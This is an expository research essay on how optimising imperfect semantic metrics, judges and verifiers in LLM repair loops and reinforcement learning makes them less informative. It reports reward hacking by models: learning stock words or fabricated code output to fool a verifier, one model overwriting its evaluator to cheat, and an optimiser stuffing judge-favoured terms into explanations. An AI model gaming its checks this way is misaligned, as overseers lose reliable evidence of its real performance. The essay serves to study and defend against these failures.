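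A failed comparison is weak evidence about the first formula, which is the one a user would want. In the check, most of the 11 failing rules had a faithful first formula, so the error must have come in a later stage. The annotator also marked the stage where each failing rule first lost meaning, and agreed with the judge on seven of the 11.

NLI's flags have a similar weakness, because the back-translation can be wrong when the formula is right. The researchers checked a handful of passing rules that NLI had labeled Contradiction or Unrelated, and judged most of the flags to be real drift. The most common problem was an exemption that had turned into a duty. One rule states that the duties of a driver being overtaken do not apply when overtaking on the right is permitted. Its back-translation required the driver to move right and not accelerate whenever the overtaking was not on the right.

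A minority of the flags were false alarms. One rule requires a driver at a stop sign to yield the right-of-way, and the back-translation stated the rule as a ban on entering the intersection if another vehicle is in it or is an immediate hazard. NLI gave this pair a contradiction probability of 0.84, although the annotator considered the two equivalent in practice. The error was predictable because NLI has a known bias towards shared words, and the back-translation used the schema's vocabulary instead of the statute's. Repeating the translation with the same schema would often produce the same false alarm.

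### Equivalence rose, but drift barely fell

Amrollahi and colleagues report drift rates within each group but not the total before and after repair. Adding up their tables for the four main configurations shows that diagnosed repair raised the number of equivalent outcomes from 258 to 378 of 453, while the number with drift fell only from 86 to 80.

The same addition works for the other repair methods. None of them touched a rule that had passed at the start, so subtraction also gives the number of newly equivalent outcomes that had drift.

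| Method | Equivalent outcomes | Outcomes with drift | Newly equivalent | Newly equivalent with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 258 | 86 | – | – |
| Random stage | 337 | 89 | 79 | 19 (24%) |
| Start again | 352 | 87 | 94 | 21 (22%) |
| Diagnosed stage | 378 | 80 | 120 | 18 (15%) |

Part of the explanation is that NLI compares the original rule with the back-translation, while a third-stage repair rewrites only the second formula. If the solver then finds the formulas equivalent, the rule moves from the failing group to the passing group with its NLI scores unchanged. Claude picked the third stage in 55% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 60% on the wildlife rules, so a large part of its repair work could not have reduced drift.

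A flat drift total does not prove that the repairs failed, because many of them did not involve the texts that NLI compares. But the rise in equivalence overstates the improvement in the translations, because a third-stage repair does not change the first formula. A user who wants a formal version of the statute gets the same formula with or without the repair. If the third stage was at fault, the repair removes a false alarm about a good formula, but if the judge overlooked an earlier error, as it seems to have done with the fire hose, the user loses a warning they needed.

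Third-stage repairs can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.2 picked the third stage in only 14% of its traffic diagnoses and in none of its wildlife diagnoses, so nearly all its repairs rewrote the back-translation, and most rewrote the first formula as well. Drift in the GPT-5.2 runs still fell only from 46 outcomes to 44, compared with 40 to 36 in the Claude runs. Starting again replaced every text except the original rule, and total drift rose by one.

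Two reasons are plausible. The NLI score may have depended mostly on things that repair can't change, such as the schema's vocabulary. Or there may have been few bad first formulas to fix, as the human check suggests, at least for Claude. The published results can't separate the two, and doing so would require a person to grade the same rules before and after repair.

The last column of the table bears on a separate concern, that optimising the formal check makes passing it less informative. Before repair, 24.1% of the failing outcomes had drift. After random repair, the newly equivalent outcomes had drift at almost exactly that rate, so passing on a later attempt was no sign that the meaning had been preserved. With diagnosed repair the rate was 15%, the same as among the rules that had passed at the start. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the way the judge sorts rules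 explains some of them. If only the second formula was wrong, the back-translation was already sound, and a good judge sends exactly those rules to a third-stage repair. Still, the numbers fit the idea that retrying until a check passes weakens the check, and that a judge of meaning inside the loop can offset this.

### If NLI had decided when to stop

If the program had also required NLI to label a pair Equivalent before accepting a rule, it would have sent back more than half of the outcomes with equivalent formulas, because only 42.4% of them got that label. For diagnosed repair, the tables imply that it would have sent back 212 of the 378 equivalent outcomes. The effect would have been much worse on the wildlife rules, where NLI gave that label to 21% of the equivalent outcomes, than on the traffic rules, where the figure was 55%.

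Many of these pairs fell short because the back-translations were wordy. Amrollahi and colleagues give this explanation for the large Strengthened group, whose rules they say were formalised correctly. A back-translation that spells out extra conditions can follow from the original rule without implying it, in which case the entailment probability is high in only one direction.

The human check found a fault in one of the 14 passing formulas, and at that rate about 27 of the 378 would be faulty. Even if NLI had caught all 27, 185 of the 212 outcomes it sent back would have had faithful formulas. Fourteen rules are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share of faulty formulas could be several times higher. Still, a large part of the extra work would probably have gone into rewriting good translations.

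The rewriting could also do harm. The judge has to name a stage that lost meaning, even if none did. GPT-5.2 would usually have named the first stage, and the model would then have rewritten a formula that was probably correct. Repairing the second stage would leave the formula unchanged but could mislead the researchers, because a back-translation that borrowed more of the statute's wording could score higher. After three rounds, the program would have recorded any rule that still lacked the label as a failure, however good its formula was.

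NLI would also have been a poor replacement for the solver. It labelled 38.4% of the outcomes with non-equivalent formulas as Equivalent, only four points below the rate for outcomes with equivalent formulas.

All this counts heavily against one stopping rule. A more lenient rule would send a translation back only if NLI labelled it Contradiction or Unrelated. That would have returned 57 of the 378 outcomes, and the researchers' own inspection suggests that most of those flags were real. A team that wanted better translations might reasonably have tried it. But every accepted translation would then have been free of drift by construction, so the comparison between 16.2% and 28.7% would have been worthless as evidence about whether equivalent formulas keep their meaning.

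### How separate was the metric?

NLI passes the random-number test for a diagnostic, but the LLM judge inside the loop also estimated meaning, and it shaped every diagnosed repair. The judge had less influence than a stopping rule would have, because the program called it only after the solver had found a difference, and its approval could never end the loop.

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude as the judge raised the number of equivalent outcomes in the GPT-5.2 runs from 184 to 208 of 226, and the number with drift fell from 44 to 39. A difference of five could easily be chance, but there is no sign that better semantic feedback inside the loop increased drift. The experiment therefore supports keeping one semantic metric outside the loop more than it supports keeping all of them out.

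The definition of drift is also somewhat suspect, because it consists of the only two categories that were more common among the failing rules. If every label other than Equivalent had counted as drift, the rates would have been nearly the same, at 57.6% for equivalent formulas and 61.6% for the rest. However, the first version of the paper, which covered only the traffic rules, already used the narrower definition, so the wildlife rules were a fresh test of it. In that test, the gap before repair went the same way for both models, but with 153 outcomes it was small enough to be chance.

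Amrollahi and colleagues suggest bringing NLI into the loop in future work, but they did not run such a version. Their results show what a held-out metric can reveal about a loop, while the harm from optimising that metric is still a prediction.

### The same rule for a conversational metric

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) make that kind of prediction in more detail in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, a paper on chatbots. They use "repair" in a different sense, to mean a chatbot revising its position during a conversation, and they want to know whether it does so for good reasons or because the user is annoyed. In their tests, a user expresses a contested view and asks for advice, then insists on agreement without offering new evidence.

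The Pluralistic Repair Score multiplies three ratings of the chatbot's second reply, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The first rating is 1 if the reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the reply names a conflicting view or conflicting evidence, and 0 otherwise. The third is 0 for giving up an earlier position under pressure, 0.5 for revising it with mixed motives, and 1 for either revising it for a stated new reason or justifiably refusing to revise it. Human coders gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.21 over 198 conversations and GPT-4o an average of 0.14 over 100.

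Vishwarupe and colleagues state that the score is descriptive and not a training objective, and they predict four ways optimising it would fail. A model might add empty phrases such as "some say X, others say Y" whether or not anyone holds the other view. It might mention a conflict as a matter of style when no real conflict exists. It might keep its position even when the user supplies decisive evidence. And it might learn to produce whatever surface features the coders look for.

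They did not train a model to test these predictions, but the third follows fairly directly from how they built the score and the test. The users in the test never offer new evidence, so a chatbot can get full marks without ever changing its position, as long as it justifies that position and mentions the other side. Training on these conversations would therefore not teach it when to change its position.

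The fourth prediction involves a conflict between making a metric reliable and making it hard to game. The coders at first agreed poorly on why a chatbot had changed its position, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers then tightened the rules, partly by requiring coders to support any rating of a revision as principled with a word-for-word quotation from the reply. Kappa rose to 0.74 for Claude's conversations. But a model can easily learn to supply a quotable reason, whether or not that reason influenced the revision.

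Vishwarupe and colleagues are less strict about development than about training. They consider the score safe for "hill-climbing during research", which means trying changes to a system and keeping those that raise the score. Selecting changes this way would make the score a target even if no model trained on it. The four failures could then arise more slowly, through the researchers' choices.

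## Why does a noisy metric become less informative once it is optimised?

The Texas experiment did not optimise its semantic metric, so it could not show what doing so would have done. But a program that selects outputs by an imperfect score is partly selecting for the score's errors. Whether the outputs also get worse depends on what kind of errors they are.

### Choosing the best of many

Suppose each candidate translation has a true value *V*, and the metric reports a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is an error independent of *V*. *V* and *E* each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the score, so a candidate with score *s* has an expected true value of *s*/2.

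Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed values and errors. If the true values average μ and the errors average zero, the expected true value is

μ + (*s* − μ) × Var(*V*) / [Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)].

The fraction is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences in quality. It is one half here, and would be 0.8 if the errors had a quarter of the variance of the true values.

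Suppose a program generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1, so the winning score averages about 3.5, and the winner's true value averages about 1.8. Selection helps a great deal, since a random candidate's true value averages 0, although selecting with a perfect metric would have raised the average to 2.5. But the winner's score is now about twice its true value on average, whereas a random candidate's score equals its true value on average.

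| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Correlation of score and true value among winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that the developer repeats the selection for many source texts and then compares the winners. The winners' scores are all high and close together, but the errors in those scores still differ widely. So the score accounts for only about 16% of the variation in true value among winners from sets of 100, compared with half among ordinary candidates.

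A developer who knows the variances can correct the overstatement by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat: "just use Bayes!" But halving the scores leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help the developer tell which winners are good.

Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse, after the title of a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. If three options are all worth zero and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard error, replacing the 0.22 first printed, and 0.07 when they differ by three. The overstatement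 is therefore largest when the options are about equally good, which is also when there is least to gain from choosing between them.

### Retrying until a judge approves

A repair loop can select in the same way, one candidate at a time. Suppose a judge passes 90% of faithful translations and 15% of unfaithful ones, and a program retranslates each item until the judge passes the result. Each attempt is made without feedback from earlier attempts. Suppose also that 80% of the items are easy, with a 75% chance that any attempt is faithful, and the other 20% are hard, with a 5% chance.

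On the first attempt, 61% of the translations are faithful (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.05). The judge also passes about 61%, because its false acceptances and false rejections happen to cancel out. After unlimited retries, the judge passes 100% of the translations, but only 81% are faithful. Retrying removes about half of the errors, but it also makes the pass rate, which was almost exactly right on the first attempt, 19 points too high.

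A pass multiplies the odds that a translation is faithful by six, because faithful translations pass 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 15%. For an easy item, the odds rise from 3:1 to 18:1, a probability of 95%. For a hard item, they rise from 1:19 to 6:19, or only 24%. More retries can't raise these probabilities, because they only ensure that every item ends with a pass. Hard items make up a fifth of the total, but their share of the errors rises from about half before repair to 78% afterwards.

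| Attempt that passed | Share of all items | Share of these that are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 90% |
| Second | 19% | 84% |
| Third | 7% | 70% |
| Fourth | 3% | 52% |
| Fifth or later | 9% | 28% |

The final verdict is the same for every item, but the number of attempts still separates good translations from bad ones. If the program stopped after three failed attempts, it would leave 13% of the items to a person, and 87% of the translations it accepted would be faithful.

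Before repair, a developer who knew the judge's error rates could also calculate the true figure from the pass rate: (60.75 − 15) / (90 − 15) = 61%. After repair, the same calculation gives 113%. The calculation assumes that the judge's verdicts did not affect which outputs it was measuring, but in the repair loop they did.

To get past 81%, the developer needs a better translator or a judge with a higher ratio of true to false acceptances. Useful feedback would raise the translator's chances on each attempt, which systems such as Sage aim to do. A stricter judge might help too, but it is hard to predict how much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, cites a theoretical result that the limit depends on how the checker behaves when it makes almost no false acceptances, and that developers can't predict this from small-scale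 tests.

### Rare, large errors

In both examples the score became misleading while the outputs kept improving. This is guaranteed when the errors are independent and normally distributed, because the expected true value in Gao and colleagues' formula always rises with the score. Over-optimisation, where further optimisation stops helping or does harm, requires a different kind of error.

One kind of error is rare but very large. In the best-of-100 example, suppose a fault gives one output in 1,000 an extra 10 points, whatever its quality. The correlation between score and true value falls only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a validation set of 500 outputs would probably contain no faulty scores. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates still has a true value of about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 1.6. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 has a true value of only about 1.0, because a set that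 large usually contains an output with a faulty score, which is then selected.

The fault crudely approximates a heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

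Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this work to errors that depend on the goal. They distinguish four possible outcomes as a selector raises the minimum score it accepts.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | Example of a sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the score stays correlated with it | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, but the correlation fades to zero | Goal and error jointly normal, with the goal varying more |
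| Weak | Its average stays below some level short of the maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low |

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, even a strong dependence between them can't make optimisation harmful unless the score is negatively correlated with the goal from the start. Ordinary validation would reveal that correlation, so unexpected harm requires a distribution that isn't jointly normal.

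In the strong case, where optimising the metric lowers the goal, much of the harm comes from dependence between the error and the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the outputs with the lowest goal values have the largest errors, so a search for high scores finds nearly worthless outputs. Giving the error a thinner tail in this example makes the goal fall faster, because a very large error then occurs only when the goal is even closer to zero.

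These limits don't apply literally to an NLI model, whose probabilities can't exceed 1. For a bounded score, a developer needs to know what the highest-scoring outputs are like. If a few badly wrong translations score 0.99 and most good ones score 0.9, a long enough search will find the wrong ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of such tails in real applications, because their theory can't determine which case a given metric falls under.

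### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Random errors affect training differently from selection. A retry loop can keep a single output that scored well by chance, but training reinforces general patterns of output, and a model can't learn a pattern that makes random errors fall in its favour.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and a program rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Suppose the verifier randomly rejects a share *f* of right answers and accepts a share *m* of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one earns *m*. The difference is 1 − *f* − *m*, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and would be 0.75 for the judge in the retry example. The signal is weaker but still favours right answers, and the model has nothing to exploit because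 no feature of a wrong answer makes it more likely to be accepted. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that training succeeds if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random reward errors affect training on basic programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse the test results for its whole group of answers. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the model Qwen3 8B finished within one percentage point of its score with clean rewards. At 30% it lost about two points, and from 40% its performance dropped substantially. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that level could be somewhat larger than one point.

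Random noise can do more harm than this. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual answers or tests instead of whole groups, just 10% noise lowered the score at each run's best checkpoint by 3 to 5 points. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can also leave the model worse at the end.

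The errors of real judges were more harmful. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both their accuracy and their pattern of errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effect of the pattern of errors by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that was perfect except for one planted error. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early because every answer now earned the reward. In another run, the word was "python", and the model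 learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

The two words differed in how good the answers containing them had been before training. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would have assigned to those answers. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage faded because the rewards for correct answers worked against them.

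The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number, and training levelled off. A second accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer mistakes, but the results were worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. A third rejected every answer in English, which at first meant rejecting nearly all correct answers, but this only slowed training because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

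Using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

NLI tends to overrate texts that share words, so training a translator on NLI scores would probably reward copying the source's wording. Translation quality could then plateau or collapse, depending on whether translations that copy the wording are better or worse than average to begin with. A developer could measure this before training.

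Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real judges. In one study, a judge approved stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted. But in a third, faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed.

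*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies a different kind of error from Plesner and colleagues, whose findings it seems to contradict. Its main source of noise was wrong reference answers generated by a model, which stay the same whenever the question comes up. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Fixed errors don't average out over time. A model can learn wrong answers to particular questions from them without learning a trick that works on every question.

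Gupta and Joshi conclude that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. But the mechanism depends only on whether a system can produce the outputs that a metric overrates, so there is little reason to expect semantic metrics to be exempt.

### Outputs unlike those used for validation

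A metric's accuracy is measured on a particular set of outputs, and optimisation changes the outputs a model produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where surface features can dominate the score. Even without optimisation, a judge can fail on unfamiliar material, as the smaller CriticLean model did when its accuracy fell to near chance on graduate mathematics.

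A judge can also miss a larger share of errors as the model's outputs improve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. If a developer measures a judge's false acceptance rate before training, the true rate may therefore be higher by the end.

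Optimising a metric can also reduce whatever it leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, whose sum is the true value. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* to be at most 20. The proxy measures only *x*. Starting from *x* = *y* = 3, maximising the proxy raises *x* to about 4.25 and reduces *y* to zero, so the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from *x* = *y* = 2, the same optimisation raises the true value from 4 to about 4.25. Optimising the proxy does harm in the long run if the starting point has so much of the unmeasured feature that losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain in the measured one.

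This mechanism does damage only if what the metric measures competes with what it misses, so the example needs a trade-off between the features. In translation, familiar wording could compete with precision. A back-translation that closely follows the statute's language scores well on NLI, but it may be less exact about what the formula requires.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these effects into four variants of Goodhart's law:

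- In the regressional variant, selection for a score also selects for its random errors, as in the two worked examples.
- In the extremal variant, optimisation moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal variant, someone raises the score by a route that does not affect the goal. Careful translators may tend to reuse a statute's terms, for example, but ordering a model to reuse them does not make it careful.
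- In the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals break the relationship, as when banks respond to a central bank's target.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies. But in a more recent experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

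### How far can developers push a metric?

Gao and colleagues were the first to fit curves to over-optimisation in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to score answers as a person might. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. For the best of *n* candidates, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score followed

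*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The α term is the initial gain and the β term the growing loss. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and so tolerated more optimisation. Increasing the size of the model under optimisation made little difference to where the peak fell.

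Under the selection formula, independent normal errors can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant, in which proxies fail on outputs unlike their training data. The researchers chose the curves because they fitted the data, and the constants come from one family of GPT-3 models that is now very old.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. In its model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no benefit, so the optimisation budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. If all the comparisons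 are relevant to the task, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the theoretical maximum gain by only about a quarter.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies. In both versions, the benefit of extra data falls off steeply. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a new model.

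In Aouad and colleagues' theory, an ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true value given the data, and gives an average score to any response it has no data on. Optimising this proxy eventually stops helping but never does harm on average, so limited data does not make the old downward curve inevitable. The decline comes from proxies that give high scores to unfamiliar outputs without good evidence, which a learned semantic metric can easily do.

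In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't predict the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues' work is a partial exception, because a curve they fitted on up to 1,000 candidates correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. But they needed gold scores to fit the curve, and the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. Neth suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, which is sensible if the developer can detect that fall using something other than the score being optimised.

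## What happened when semantic metrics were put inside repair loops?

The Texas loop used a solver to decide when to stop. Sage, a system that translates competition mathematics into Lean, instead uses an LLM judge inside the repair loop to decide when a statement is good enough. A second judge grades the finished statements without influencing them. *Sage* reports both judges' verdicts for runs with and without the first judge in the loop.

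### Two judges, one inside the loop

The judge inside Sage's loop, called the rater, is the same model that writes the translations, Qwen3.6-27B. It scores each statement on seven points, including whether anything is missing, wrong or added and how natural the Lean code is. If a statement falls below the cut-off on any of the seven, the rater writes a critique and drafts a repair. The program compiles the draft and sends it to a corrector, along with the critique and the compiler's error messages. The loop ends when a statement compiles and meets the rater's cut-offs, or after five rounds. The rater is therefore a target in two ways, because its critique and draft go into the next prompt and its verdict helps decide when the loop stops.

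The outside judge is a different model, Gemma4-31B. It grades each finished statement four times, and the statement counts as faithful only if all four verdicts are favourable.

The developers tested two pipelines on 300 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and supplied a worked solution with each. One pipeline writes the Lean statement in a single step. The other has four stages, in which it restates the problem, separates the assumptions from the conclusion, writes the Lean code and tidies the file. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns count only statements that also compile.

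| Pipeline | Repair uses | Compiles | Rater approves | Outside judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | No repair | 73.0 | 57.7 | 54.3 |
| Single-step | Compiler | 96.0 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| Single-step | Compiler and rater | 97.3 | 96.3 | 76.3 |
| Four-stage | No repair | 68.0 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| Four-stage | Compiler | 95.0 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| Four-stage | Compiler and rater | 96.0 | 93.7 | 77.3 |

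In the four rows where the rater had no influence, the two judges' approval rates differ by at most 3.4 points. Adding the rater to the loop raised the rater's approval rate by 23 points for the single-step pipeline and 19 for the four-stage one. The outside judge's rate rose by only 2.0 and 2.3 points, a difference of six or seven problems out of 300, which could be due to chance.

This comparison is an interpretation of the published table, and Sage's developers do not draw this conclusion themselves. They label the rater's column as the loop's optimisation target but present the 77.3% as evidence that the rater's feedback catches errors the compiler misses.

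Retrying until a judge approves is enough to produce a gap of this size, as the retry calculation showed. Excessive strictness by the outside judge is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because that judge approved 85.7% of the statements a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote for the same problems, so it could have registered a real improvement. A better explanation for part of the gap is that the rater also grades style. Some of the statements the rater rejected may have been faithful but awkward, and repairing those would raise its approval rate without affecting the outside judge's.

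Whatever the mix of causes, the rater's approval rate became a poor guide to faithfulness. Before the rater was added to the loop, its approval rate predicted the outside judge's almost exactly. Afterwards, it was 16 to 20 points higher than the judge's. It also became less useful for comparing systems. Moving from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 raised the outside judge's rate by 8.4 points but the rater's by only 2.0, because the rater was already approving nearly everything.

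### A larger gain without solutions

Nearly all the Omni-MATH problems ask for an answer, but a Lean theorem must state a claim. If a problem asks which *n* satisfies 4^*n* = 64^2, a translator with the solution can write "if 4^*n* = 64^2, then *n* = 6". Without the solution, it has to guess the answer or claim only that exactly one such *n* exists. Sage's four-stage pipeline is instructed to make the weaker claim.

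The rater helped more in this setting. The outside judge approved 42.7% of the four-stage pipeline's statements with compiler feedback alone and 50.3% with the rater added, a gain of 23 problems. Among the statements that compiled, the share approved had fallen from 48% to 45% when the developers added compiler repair, and it rose to 53% with the rater. Compiler repair had made compiling weaker evidence that a statement was faithful, and adding a semantic metric to the loop more than made up for that.

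When the developers allowed four attempts per problem, the outside judge's approval rate rose from 61.7% with one version of the pipeline to 73.3% with the other. These figures are harder to interpret because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves any of the four attempts, and it will approve some wrong ones by mistake. But both versions benefit from such mistakes, so the mistakes can't easily explain the difference.

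The outside judge is also biased toward statements that include the answer. In its prompt's examples, a statement that includes the answer is approved and one that leaves it open is faulted. When the developers classified the judge's reasons for rejecting Sage's statements, the lack of an explicit answer was among the reasons in 76.8% of rejections. The loop did not exploit this bias, since only 2.7% of the statements contained guessed answers, both with and without the rater. The bias probably hides some of the improvement, because if the judge rejects a fixed share of faithful statements, its scores omit the same share of any gain.

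Guessing was a much bigger problem in the single-step pipeline. The rater raised the outside judge's rate from 49.0% to 55.3%, but about 70% of the statements contained guessed answers, and 48.5% of the guesses that compiled were wrong. Counting only statements without a guess, the rate rose from 13.7% to 18.0%. The rater could not fix the guesses because checking them would have required solving the problems, which its developers had deliberately not asked it to do.

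The gain was probably larger without solutions because there was more to fix. After compiler repair, about 20% of the four-stage pipeline's statements compiled but failed the outside judge with solutions, compared with 53% without them. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rater's judgement. Without solutions, the loop with the rater averaged 1.49 repairs per problem and processed 63,800 tokens, compared with 0.69 repairs and 25,500 tokens for compiler feedback alone. To separate the effect of the rater's advice from that of extra attempts, Sage would need a control like the one in the Texas study, which used its extra attempts to start again.

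### How far to trust each judge

Sage's rater agreed with the majority of three Lean experts on 32 of 45 drafts (71.1%). To make the test hard, the developers had included 25 drafts that compiled but contained subtle errors. But they had classed 30 of the 45 drafts as unfaithful, so a rater that rejected everything would have scored about 67%. The rater did better on public benchmarks, matching the labels on 85.7% of pairs in ConsistencyCheck and 88.8% of the 3,752 in ProofNetVerif. Judging from the published figures, it accepted about a quarter of the unfaithful statements in ConsistencyCheck and 8% of those in ProofNetVerif.

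None of those statements had been through the repair loop. After repair, the outside judge rejected at least 21% of the single-step statements that the rater had approved, and at least 17% of the four-stage ones. No expert graded these repaired statements, so some disagreements may be the outside judge's mistakes.

The evidence for the outside judge's approvals is better. Sage's developers had a language model try to prove in Lean that 91 Olympiad theorem translations approved by Sage were equivalent to human-written versions. The model succeeded for 70. Among the remaining cases, Sage had made one clear error, and eight human versions were faulty or unfinished. In 11 cases, the two versions represented the problem so differently that nobody established whether they were equivalent.

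Experts also compared 30 of Sage's final statements with those of a translator trained specifically for the task. They preferred Sage's statement in 12 cases and the translator's in none, and judged most of the rest equally faithful. The loop's output is evidently good, but this test can't show what the rater contributed because it compares Sage with a different system.

### Loops that rewrite instructions

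Sage's loop revises one statement at a time. Other loops revise the prompt that a system uses for every task, so a mistake can spread much further. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops at a company, mostly on contract and compliance reviews. One language model proposes changes to the prompt, and a program keeps those that raise the score.

In one case, an optimiser was used to bring the ratings of a judge, which scored software from 1 to 5, closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the prompt with no rubric. A person found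 the problem during an audit. The fault was in the program's error handling, which nobody had considered part of the metric.

In a case that involved a semantic metric more directly, an agent reviewed contract clauses and explained each problem it found. An LLM judge decided whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser made the agent begin each explanation with a standard preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

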